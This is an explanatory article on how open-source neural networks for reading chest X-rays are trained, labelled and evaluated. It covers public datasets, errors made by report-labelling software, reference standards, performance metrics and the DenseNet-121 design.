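# Open-source deep networks for reading chest X-rays: how they are built, how they perform at other hospitals, and the safety risks

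## Chest X-rays, their findings and the measures used to test a classifier

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, is a two-dimensional image made by passing an X-ray beam through the chest onto a detector. It is the most common imaging examination in the world. Doctors use it to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or a possible tumour, and to check that tubes and pacemaker leads are in the right place. Since 2017, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released more than 100,000 labelled images, research groups have trained neural networks to do part of this work, and several have published the trained networks for anyone to download. A team led from the University of Warwick trained one of these, X-Raydar, on more than 2.5 million studies from six UK National Health Service hospitals.

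These networks look for findings, which are abnormalities or objects visible on the image, such as a pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall) or a chest tube. One image can show several findings. Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), in *PadChest*, separate findings from diagnoses because a diagnosis such as pneumonia also rests on symptoms, laboratory tests and physical examination. They doubt that software given only the image can diagnose as well as a doctor. Most label lists mix the two slightly. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, included pneumonia as a label for images that suggest infection, while acknowledging that it is a clinical diagnosis.

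### Why the image is hard to read

Air lets most of the beam through and looks black, bone absorbs much of it and looks white, and fluid and soft tissue appear grey. Each point on the image combines the absorption of everything along the ray's path, so a small nodule behind a rib may be almost invisible. *Lung cancer screening by single-shot dual-energy subtraction using flat-panel detector* reports that 70–80% of lung cancers are detected on chest radiographs, and attributes the misses mainly to the ribs and clavicles that lie over the lungs. *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, a 2026 evaluation, reports that software also missed some small lung cavities and faint scarring partly hidden by the clavicles or upper ribs, as well as some widened mediastinums (the central compartment of the chest) in patients who had turned or had not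 breathed in fully.

Readers also disagree with each other, and much more about some findings than others. In *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies Depending on the Qualification* (Rudolph, Fink and colleagues, 2021), nine physicians at a Munich hospital rated 563 images from 0 to 4 for four conditions, scoring each side of the chest separately. Agreement, measured with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was about 0.71 for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) but only about 0.4 for suspicious nodules. For every condition except pneumothorax, agreement was lower on the left, where the heart covers much of the lung. Residents from outside radiology agreed least among themselves.

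Smaller studies have found similar results. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, two radiologists at an Indian hospital read 60 images. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.74 for an enlarged heart, 0.52 for effusion and 0.31 for consolidation, meaning lung filled with fluid or pus. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was small, and the confidence interval for consolidation ran from 0.08 to 0.54.

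A test of a classifier needs a reference standard, a judgement used to count each output as right or wrong. Where competent readers often disagree, a score based on one reader's opinion depends partly on which reader the researchers chose. A panel vote reduces that problem, but a panel looking at the same flat image can still miss what a CT scan would show.

### Standing and bedside views

In the standard postero-anterior (PA) view, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. Patients too ill to stand usually get an antero-posterior (AP) view from a portable machine, with the detector behind them and the beam entering from the front. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is further from the detector and looks larger. The X-ray source is often closer as well. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* gives 40 inches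 as the common distance in intensive care and 72 inches as the ideal.

The heart's shadow is magnified by a factor equal to the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to heart. For example, if the heart is 8 cm from the detector and the source is 183 cm (72 inches) from it, the shadow is about 5% too wide. If the heart is 15 cm from the detector and the source is 102 cm (40 inches) from it, the shadow is 17% too wide.

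Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest, and consider the heart enlarged if the ratio is above 0.5. Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać (2021), in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, say that this cut-off is reliable only for PA views. Patients imaged at the bedside often cannot take or hold a full breath, which distorts the measurement further. A normal heart can therefore look enlarged, and Bustos and colleagues warn that a network trained on few AP images may make this mistake.

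Lying down changes how other findings look too. An effusion pools at the base of the lung with a curved upper edge when the patient is standing, but spreads into a diffuse haze that is hard to tell from disease inside the lung when the patient is lying flat. A pneumothorax is also harder to detect in a patient lying flat. The mix of views differs a good deal between datasets. About a third of the images in *MIMIC-CXR* are portable AP views (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), whereas *VinDr-CXR* includes only PA views of adults (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2022).

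### What a multi-label classifier takes in and returns

A multi-label classifier takes an image's pixels and returns a separate score between 0 and 1 for each finding on a fixed list. In *ChestX-ray8* (2017), the paper behind the NIH release, Wang, Peng and colleagues defined the training target as a row of eight digits, one per disease, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A normal image has all zeros. They later extended the list to 14 diseases. Findings can occur together, so the scores need not add up to 1. The same image might get 0.92 for effusion, 0.81 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 0.03 for fracture.

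The network usually receives less information than a radiologist does. A full-size radiograph measures roughly 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, and Irvin and colleagues shrank theirs to 320 by 320. When a study had several views, their model scored each one and kept the highest probability for each finding. It received no patient history and did not compare the images with earlier ones.

A report-writing system produces prose instead. One example is *CXR-LLaVA*, a multimodal large language model (a network that takes in an image and generates text about it) trained on 592,580 public chest radiographs. Free text can cover findings outside a fixed list and describe the location and size of an abnormality. But a sentence has no score that a hospital can compare with a threshold, and anyone counting errors must first decide what each sentence means. One product can also combine the two designs, as in *Designing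 a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation*.

### Open code, open weights and open data

"Open" can refer to a model's code, weights or data, and groups often release one without the others. The code prepares the images, defines the network and trains it. The weights are the numbers, typically millions, that training has adjusted. With the weights and the code that runs them, a hospital can try the model on its own patients without sending images elsewhere. The data are the images and their labels or reports, which outsiders need to retrain the model or search for the mistakes it learned from.

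X-Raydar's developers published its code and weights, but they released only small annotated sets from the underlying studies, consisting of 29,756 reports and 979 examinations with images. They offer the system for non-clinical evaluation only.

Open datasets also have restrictions. Users of MIMIC-CXR must complete a course on human-subjects research, obtain credentials and sign an agreement not to share the data. The cardiomegaly project just mentioned used MIMIC-CXR, so it had to illustrate its article with similar images from the NIH collection. The NIH images and labels are public, but the reports and the software that mined them are not (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*).

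Five public datasets recur throughout the research on these classifiers.

| Dataset | Hospital and country | Images | Patients | Source of labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, US | 112,120 | 30,805 | Software reading the reports; 14 labels | Wang and colleagues |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US | 224,316 | 65,240 | Rule-based software reading the reports; 14 labels | Irvin and colleagues |
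| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, US | 377,110 | 65,379 | Software reading the reports; 14 labels | Johnson and colleagues |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 | about 67,000 | Physicians reading 27% of the reports, a neural network the rest; 193 findings and diagnoses | Bustos and colleagues |
| VinDr-CXR | Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital, Vietnam | 18,000 | not stated | Radiologists reading the images; 28 labels | Nguyen and colleagues |

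VinDr-CXR is the only one of these datasets whose labels all come from radiologists who looked at the images for that purpose. Three radiologists labelled each training image, and five contributed to the labels for each test image. This manual labelling limits the dataset's size. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*, a 2026 paper, also notes that the dataset lacks patient identifiers. Researchers who re-divide its training images may therefore put images of the same person on both sides of the split, which can inflate a model's measured performance.

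The patients differ too. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues selected people who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected every chest radiograph those people had at the hospital in the same years. This selection was broader than intensive care, although Rafferty and Rajan call MIMIC-CXR intensive-care data.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

To turn a score into a yes or no, someone must set a threshold, the score above which the model reports the finding. Every image then counts as a true positive (TP), a false positive (FP), a true negative (TN) or a false negative (FN), and four ratios follow:

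- sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of images with the finding that the model flags
- specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of images without it that the model leaves alone
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are correct, also called positive predictive value
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / all images, the share of images that show the finding

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a hospital runs it on 10,000 images. If 10% show the finding, the model flags 800 of the 1,000 that have it and 450 of the 9,000 that do not, so 64% of its flags are correct. If only 1% show the finding, it flags 80 of 100 and 495 of 9,900, and precision falls to 14%. Nothing about the model has changed. In general, writing p for prevalence,

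precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

Differences this large are common. Pleural effusion appears in 40% of the CheXpert training studies and 4% of the VinDr-CXR training images. A classifier with the sensitivity and specificity above would have a precision of about 92% on CheXpert and 41% on VinDr-CXR. Even two US hospitals can differ widely. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports airspace opacity in 49% of its CheXpert training images and 22% of those from MIMIC-CXR. Some of that difference may come from how radiologists word their reports, since software extracted the labels from those reports.

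### Measures that cover every threshold

Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold varies. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the comparison always takes one image of each kind, AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. This makes it useful for comparing models, but it also means that a model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when the finding is rare.

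The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, which is also called recall. The area under this curve, or AUPRC, depends on prevalence. A model that ranks images at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.5 for effusion would therefore be barely better than guessing on CheXpert but far better than guessing on VinDr-CXR, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without the prevalence.

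Neither area shows how a classifier will perform at the threshold a hospital uses. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018), Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford compared CheXNeXt, a classifier for 14 findings, with nine radiologists. For effusion, the AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.901 for the network and 0.900 for the radiologists. At the chosen threshold, however, the network caught 67% of effusions and the board-certified radiologists caught 76%, while the network raised fewer false alarms. The group had set each threshold to maximise the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which gives no special weight to a missed disease.

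A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the finding is present. For example, about 30% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.3 should show the finding. Halving all of a well-calibrated model's scores would make its probabilities too low but leave AUROC and AUPRC unchanged, because the images would keep the same ranking. Calibration matters wherever a clinician reads the score as a risk.

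### CheXNeXt and the limits of a single-hospital test

Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNeXt on ChestX-ray14 and tested it on 420 held-out images, with the majority vote of three specialist chest radiologists as the reference standard. The network did about as well as nine other radiologists on ten findings and better on atelectasis, but worse on an enlarged heart, hiatal hernia and emphysema (an AUROC of 0.704 against 0.911). It read the whole set in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took four hours on average. The test differed from clinical practice because the readers had no patient histories or earlier images, and the group had enriched the set so that each finding had at least 50 cases by the original labels. More important for other hospitals, all 420 images came from the institution that supplied the training data, so the patients were new but the equipment, image processing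 and local mix of disease were not. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and within months Bustos and colleagues wrote that such models did not generalise across institutions. Rafferty and Rajan later trained seven network designs on each of the four larger datasets in the table and found that performance fell substantially when they tested them on the others, especially in AUPRC and F1.

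## Turning radiology reports into training labels

To train a multi-label classifier, a research group needs to know which findings each image shows. Hospital archives usually record findings only in reports, which radiologists write in ordinary sentences for other doctors. Radiologists can review and label thousands of images but not millions, so most groups use software to convert each report into a set of labels. The software's mistakes enter the training data, and they also affect the test results if the test labels were made the same way.

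### How the CheXpert labeller reads a report

A radiology report in the United States usually has an indication (why the doctor asked for the examination), findings that describe the image, and an impression that summarises the main points. Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based labeller that processes the impression in three stages.

The labeler first looks for mentions of each finding, using a long list of phrases that several radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, using rules that take account of the sentence's grammar. Some uncertainty rules run before the negation rules, and others run after them. For example, an early rule marks "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain before a negation rule that matches "exclude" can mark it as negative. Any mention that matches no rule counts as positive.

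In the last stage, the labeller combines all mentions of a finding into one label. The label is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if every mention is negative. If the impression never mentions the finding, the label stays blank.

Irvin and colleagues include a sample report that describes a net-like pattern in the lungs, possibly from an atypical infection or old scarring, and some old rib fractures. It also describes the outline of the heart and mediastinum as unremarkable and rules out consolidation, effusion and pneumothorax. The labeller marked lung opacity and fracture as positive, pneumonia as uncertain, and enlarged cardiomediastinum, consolidation, pneumothorax and effusion as negative. It left the other seven labels blank.

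A blank means only that the radiologist did not mention the finding in the impression. For training, Irvin and colleagues used three values (positive, negative and uncertain) and treated blanks as negative. This is usually right, because radiologists tend to mention what matters, but it is wrong when they leave out a finding that is old, expected or irrelevant to the question they were asked.

Developers must also decide how to handle uncertain labels, which outnumber positive ones for some findings. In the CheXpert training set, 12.8% of studies are labeled uncertain for consolidation and 6.8% positive. For pneumonia, the figures are 8.3% and 2.4%. Irvin and colleagues tried leaving these labels out of training, counting them as negative, counting them as positive, replacing them with a first model's predictions, and treating "uncertain" as a third class. They compared the results on 200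 studies that three radiologists had read. For atelectasis, counting uncertain labels as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.811 when they were counted as negative. For consolidation, counting them as negative gave the higher AUROC, 0.932 against 0.899. The confidence intervals overlap, but the pattern would make sense if Stanford's radiologists hedged about atelectasis when they thought it was present and about consolidation when they doubted it.

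Irvin and colleagues tested the CheXpert labeller on 1,000 other reports that two radiologists had annotated. Across all findings, its F1 score was 0.969 for detecting mentions, 0.952 for denials and 0.848 for uncertainty. Scores for individual findings varied more. The F1 for denials was 0.977 for pneumothorax but 0.750 for pneumonia, and the F1 for uncertainty about lung opacity was only 0.286. The labeller behind the NIH dataset did worse on every task. For mentions of an enlarged heart, it scored 0.647, against 0.973 for the CheXpert labeller. Local phrasing probably explains part of the gap, because all the test reports came from Stanford, where Irvin and colleagues had developed their rules.

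### Trained labellers and X-Raydar's taxonomy

Rules are easy to inspect, but someone has to foresee every way of phrasing a finding. In *CheXbert*, Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) instead used a neural network pretrained on biomedical text. They trained it first on the rule-based labeller's output, which is easy to produce in bulk, and then on a small set of reports annotated by experts. They enlarged the expert-annotated set with paraphrases, made by translating the reports into another language and back. The network outperformed the best earlier rule-based labeller.

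The developers of X-Raydar-NLP, the report labeller that supplied X-Raydar's training labels, trained it on 23,230 manually annotated NHS reports. They tested it on 4,551 more from the same six hospitals, then ran it over the archive of 1.94 million usable reports. The test therefore did not measure how well the labeller handles a new hospital's phrasing. According to *Can open-source AI algorithms help clinical deployment?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the labeller produces binary labels. A sentence such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" must then become a yes or a no, whereas with the CheXpert labeller, whoever trains the classifier makes that choice.

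A labeller also needs a taxonomy, the list of findings into which it sorts the radiologists' many phrases. X-Raydar has 37, with terms based on two standard radiology vocabularies, the Fleischner Society glossary and RadLex. (The table on the project's website has 39 rows, including "normal anatomy" and "medical object", and does not explain the difference.) Several choices in this taxonomy affect what the image classifier can learn:

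- "Parenchymal opacification" covers consolidation, airspace opacity and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), for which CheXpert has three separate labels.
- "Interstitial opacification / fibrosis" covers both permanent scarring and Kerley B lines, which are thin lines that often come from the fluid overload of heart failure. Doctors treat the two conditions differently, but a classifier trained on the merged label gives one score for both.
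- "Pleural effusion" includes blunting of the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs. A small effusion can blunt this corner, but so can an old pleural scar.
- Pneumonia has no label. This keeps a clinical diagnosis off the list, but a hospital cannot compare X-Raydar's output directly with a test set labelled for pneumonia.

In other areas, the taxonomy is more detailed than CheXpert's. It has separate labels for rib and clavicle fractures, and a label for pneumoperitoneum, which is free air in the abdomen that can be a sign of a perforated bowel.

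### Attaching a report's labels to an image

A report describes a whole study, which may contain several images. Johnson and colleagues report that the images in MIMIC-CXR come from 227,835 studies, or about 1.7 images per study. Researchers usually copy the study's labels to every image in it. A small effusion may be visible behind the lung on the side view but hidden on the frontal view, yet both images get a positive label. The classifier then trains on a frontal image with little or no sign of the effusion.

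The radiologist may also have known things that are not in the image, such as the patient's history or the appearance of an earlier X-ray. "Heart size is stable" is useful to a doctor who remembers the last report, but it does not indicate whether the heart is enlarged, and the CheXpert labeller marks it as uncertain.

### A denial of pneumonia that became a positive label

Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report on a patient with a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma who had developed a fever. The doctor had asked for an X-ray to look for pneumonia. The radiologist found well-aerated lungs with no consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax. The mediastinum was abnormal but unchanged, consistent with the known lymphoma. The impression reads only "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," yet the public label for pneumonia is positive.

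The labeller's rules may explain this. "Pneumonia" is on the phrase list, so the labeller counts it as a mention. Grammatically, "no" modifies "consolidation", while "pneumonia" is the object of "suggest". If no negation rule links "no" to "pneumonia", the mention matches no rule and becomes positive by default. Rafferty and Rajan print a second report with almost the same wording, "No definite focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which is also labelled positive for pneumonia. Two radiologists who looked at that image found nothing abnormal.

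The first report also mentions a Port-A-Cath, an implanted device for giving drugs into a vein, but only in the findings section. A labeller that reads only the impression would leave "support devices" blank. If blanks count as negative, the training image would be labelled as having no device, although the port is plainly visible.

### Two radiologists check the public labels

To find out how common such errors are, Rafferty and Rajan drew 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, with 20 for each of six labels. Two board-certified radiologists looked at each image and either agreed with its label or proposed a correction. The table gives the share of labels that each radiologist rejected.

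| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 15% | 20% | 15% | 25% |
| Cardiomegaly | 20% | 5% | 50% | 35% |
| Pleural effusion | 45% | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| Pneumonia | 55% | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Pneumothorax | 70% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Lung cancer | 85% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| All | 48% | 41% | 51% | 50% |

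The researchers then checked the written report for every image on which at least one radiologist had rejected the label. For CheXpert, the report agreed with the radiologists in 64 of 70 cases. For MIMIC-CXR, it agreed with the radiologists in 61 cases, with the label in eight, and with neither in five. (These add up to 74, although the article gives 71 disputed images.) In most disputed cases, the original radiologist had been right and the software had misread the report.

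Some of the rejections in the lung cancer row may come from a renamed label. The CheXpert labeller has no label for lung cancer. Rafferty and Rajan renamed its "lung lesion" label to "lung cancer", on a radiologist's advice, to match it with labels in other datasets. A radiologist can reasonably reject "lung cancer" for an image with a harmless nodule that "lung lesion" would describe correctly.

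It may seem odd that radiologists rejected most of the pneumothorax labels when the labeller had an F1 of 0.977 for recognising denials of pneumothorax. The two results can both be true, because reports mention pneumothorax mostly to rule it out. Suppose that 1,000 reports mention it and 970 of them deny it. If the labeller misreads 3% of the denials, it creates 29 false positives beside 30 real cases. Almost half of its positive labels are then wrong, although it read 97% of the reports correctly. High overall accuracy hides this problem. In a comparison reported by AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, the CheXpert labeller was 92.6% accurate on 3,665 Indiana University examinations, with three radiologists' annotations as the reference. That figure includes all the findings that were absent and that the software correctly left out. (The four labellers in the comparison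 all did poorly for patients over 80, EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation* adds.)

The rejection rate of about half can't be taken as the error rate for the full datasets, because Rafferty and Rajan took equal numbers of images for each label, which gives rare and difficult findings more weight than they have in the full datasets. Five of the six groups also consist of images with a positive label for a disease, so the audit measures false positives well but gives little information about findings that the labels missed. With 20 images in each group, one changed opinion moves that group's figure by five percentage points, and the two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images.

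Large language models have not removed the need for such checks. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, used GPT-4o to extract abnormal findings from reports and a smaller model to sort them into 12 labels. They then selected 1,000 studies to cover all the labels and a range of difficulty. Three chest radiologists reviewed each study without seeing the report. In 61.9% of the studies, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the suggested labels. This test was strict, because "agree mostly" counted as disagreement and most studies had two or more labels, any one of which could keep a reviewer from fully agreeing. Radiologists still often wanted to change something in a modern labeller's output, though the result cannot be compared directly with the rejection rates in the earlier audit.

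### Reports, panels, CT scans and diagnoses as reference standards

Even perfect labelling software could only reproduce what is in the report. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) shows one way to measure that limit. It compares labels that radiologists assigned from the CheXpert reports with labels that radiologists assigned from the images. Because this comparison involves no labelling software, any difference must come from what the report left out or added, or from disagreement between readers.

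A panel of radiologists avoids the gaps in reports, but its verdict depends on how the members resolve disagreements. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 images from five Indian hospitals. They tried a majority vote, a rule that counted a finding as present if any reader saw it, and up to two rounds of anonymous written discussion. They measured agreement between the panels' verdicts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

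| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best rule for combining readers' labels depends on why the readers disagree. With fractures, some readers overlook a thin line on a rib but usually accept it once another reader points it out, so a majority vote discards correct observations. With oedema, readers see the same haze but differ on how much of it counts, and discussion helps them agree on a cut-off. No method worked well for nodules.

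A CT scan can reveal abnormalities that both panels missed, but using it as the reference has other problems. Doctors order CT for only some patients, often the sicker or more puzzling ones, so a test set limited to people with a scan may not resemble everyday practice. Disease can also change between the X-ray and the scan. Finally, CT shows some abnormalities that are invisible on an X-ray, and these count as misses for any person or model reading the X-ray.

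Even CT does not settle whether a patient has pneumonia, which is a clinical diagnosis. In *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 595,000 frontal images from CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, labelled from routine reports. The network reached an AUROC of 0.985 on held-out images from the same datasets. They then tested it on X-rays from 430 patients with suspected pneumonia, 200 in Geneva and 230 in Paris. An expert panel had decided afterwards which of these patients had pneumonia, using all their scans, laboratory results, clinical records and later outcomes. The AUROC fell to 0.738 in Geneva and 0.735 in Paris.

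Senior radiologists who read the same X-rays did about as well as the network. In Paris, the radiologist's AUROC was 0.717. Emergency physicians did worse, at 0.577 in Geneva and 0.635 in Paris, although they also had the patients' clinical information. Radiologists reading CT reached 0.820 and 0.919, but the experts had seen those scans when they set the reference, which favours CT.

Hofmeister and colleagues conclude that tests against radiologists' readings have overestimated the performance of such models. The radiologists' results support this, since they suggest that an X-ray alone does not hold enough information for an AUROC near 0.98. But the reference standard cannot explain the whole fall, because the patients and hospitals also changed. The new patients were harder to diagnose. Everyone in the two cohorts had suspected pneumonia, and about half of those in Geneva had chronic heart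 failure, which can look similar on an X-ray. The starting AUROC of 0.985 is also doubtful. Hofmeister and colleagues count 62,298 pneumonia cases in CheXpert, while Irvin and colleagues list only about 20,000 training studies as positive or uncertain for pneumonia. Hofmeister and colleagues also describe their data split in numbers of images rather than patients. If images of the same patient were in both the training and test sets, the 0.985 would be too high.

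### How wrong labels change a test score

Label errors can make a good model look worse or a flawed one look better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show an effusion, and the labeller marks 90 of those 100 as positive but also wrongly marks 18 of the other 900. One model flags exactly the 100 real effusions, while another reproduces the labeller's output, including its mistakes. When both are scored against the labeller's output, the first model appears to make 28 errors and the second appears to make none.

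| Model | Sensitivity and precision against the labels | Sensitivity and precision against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every real effusion and nothing else | 83% and 90% | 100% and 100% |
| Reproduces the labels | 100% and 100% | 90% and 83% |

A researcher who had only the labels would choose the wrong model, because the faultless model would be counted wrong for ten correct flags that the labels missed and for 18 images that it correctly did not flag.

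An image classifier doesn't use the report, so it can reproduce a labeller's mistakes on new patients only if those mistakes correlate with something visible in the image. For example, a labeller might misread "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" as a positive finding. If radiologists write that phrase mostly about patients with cancer and a fever, and many of those patients have an implanted port, false pneumonia labels will cluster on images with ports. A network can learn that association and score well on a test set from the same hospital, labelled by the same software. Errors unrelated to the image lower the measured score, since no model can predict them.

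AuntMinnie reports that X-Raydar's mean AUROC was 0.92 on labels from its own report labeller and 0.86 on labels from a panel of radiologists. Errors shared by the training and test labels could explain part of the difference, but the two test sets also contained different images.

Research groups sometimes ask radiologists to review a model's apparent false positives, and find that many were correct. If the groups correct only those labels, the measured precision can rise but never fall. A fair review also needs a random sample of the images on which the model and the labels agree, because errors common to both appear only there.

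## Building a network that detects many findings

Once an archive has labels, a research group can train the image classifier. Most open classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. The 121-layer DenseNet-121, a network of this type, became a standard for chest X-rays after the Stanford group behind CheXNeXt used it for an earlier model, CheXNet. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 review, reports that CheXNet had a higher F1 score for pneumonia than the average radiologist. Researchers still use CheXNet as a starting point. *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* (2025), for example, describes an attempt to replicate the model on all 14 NIH findings and improve on it with newer designs.

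### One image through a DenseNet-121

Hospitals store radiographs as DICOM files, which usually hold 12 to 16 bits per pixel, enough for thousands of shades of grey. Many public datasets use PNG or JPEG files with only 256 shades. Before a network can process an image, software has to decode the file, invert it if bone is stored as dark, and rescale the pixel values to the range used in training. Mistakes in these steps often make the scores worse without triggering an error message. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) complain in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* that developers often document these steps poorly, so users must look up the expected bit depth and scaling in the source code.

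TorchXRayVision is an open library of chest X-ray datasets and models. The example code on its *Image Classification* page crops a two-dimensional image array to its central square, runs the model and prints each finding's name and score. The library's DenseNet-121 works at 224 by 224 pixels, so larger images must be shrunk. For a radiograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, the crop removes 500 pixels from each end of the longer side, and shrinking then merges about 80 original pixels into one. If the square covers 35 cm of the patient, each remaining pixel is about 1.6 mm wide, which can blur the thin edge of a small pneumothorax.

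The network turns these pixels into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a pattern occurs. It has an initial layer of 64 filters, followed by four blocks of 6, 12, 24 and 16 layers. The network is called "dense" because each layer in a block receives the outputs of all the earlier layers. Each layer then adds 32 maps. Between blocks, the network halves the number of maps and their width and height. It ends with 1,024 maps of 7 by 7 cells. Neighbouring cells are 32 input pixels apart, but each cell depends on a wider area of the image.

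Global average pooling then replaces each map with the mean of its 49 values, leaving 1,024 numbers, g₁ to g₁₀₂₄. A linear layer combines them into one score, called a logit, for each finding c:

z_c = b_c + w_c,1 g₁ + w_c,2 g₂ + … + w_c,1024 g₁₀₂₄

Finally, a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts each logit z to a number between 0 and 1. Logits of 2.44, 1.45 and −3.48 become 0.92, 0.81 and 0.03. Each finding has its own sigmoid, whereas networks that sort photographs into exclusive categories usually end in a softmax function, which makes the scores add up to 1.

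The linear layer for 18 findings has 18,450 of the network's about 7 million weights. The findings share all the other weights, so images of a common finding can help train the filters used to detect a rare one.

Averaging and weighting are both sums, so they can be done in either order. Applying a finding's weights at each of the 49 cells first gives a coarse map of how much each part of the image contributed to the logit. This map is often shown to users as an explanation. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that it is an exact rearrangement of the score. Averaging also puts small findings at a disadvantage. A nodule may strongly activate one cell and raise the mean by only a forty-ninth of that activation, while an enlarged heart can activate a dozen cells.

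The main alternative to a convolutional network is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them in every layer. On ChestX-ray14, Chapagai and colleagues obtained a mean AUROC of 0.847 with a DenseNet-121 and 0.837 with a vision transformer. The confidence intervals overlap, so the choice of design made little difference on this dataset.

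### The loss function and missing labels

During training, a loss function measures how far each output is from its label, and the software adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy. For one finding on one image, with label y (1 for present, 0 for absent) and output p, the class-weighted form is

loss = −[w₊ · y · ln p + w₋ · (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)].

If both weights are 1 and the finding is present, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The total loss is the sum of these losses over all findings and images.

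Without class weights, rare findings have little influence on that total. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) lists 13,914 training images with infiltration in ChestX-ray14 but only 144 with a hernia. In the whole dataset, 227 of 112,120 images, or 0.2%, have a hernia label. A network that returned 0.002 for hernia on every image would have an average loss of 0.015 on that finding. Infiltration has a prevalence of 17.7%, and returning 0.177 for it on every image would give an average loss of 0.467. Learning to recognise every infiltration can therefore reduce the loss about 30 times as much as learning to recognise every hernia.

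To correct this, developers can set w₊ to the share of images without the finding and w₋ to the share with it. Each hernia image then counts 493 times as much as an image without one. But the outputs are no longer probabilities, because minimising the weighted loss multiplies the true odds by w₊/w₋. An image with a 1% chance of showing a hernia would get a score of 0.83. AUROC stays the same, but a clinician who read 0.83 as the risk would greatly overestimate it. The weights also magnify label errors, because an image wrongly labelled as showing a hernia counts 493 times as much too.

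Another problem arises when developers combine datasets. ChestX-ray14 has a label for hernia but none for fracture, while CheXpert has one for fracture but none for hernia. TorchXRayVision's main DenseNet-121 learned 18 findings from six public sources, including the four large US and Spanish datasets described earlier. The library records a missing label as "not a number", and its training code leaves that entry out of the loss. With m = 1 for a known label and m = 0 for a missing one, the masked loss is

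total loss = sum of (m × loss) / sum of m, taken over all images and findings.

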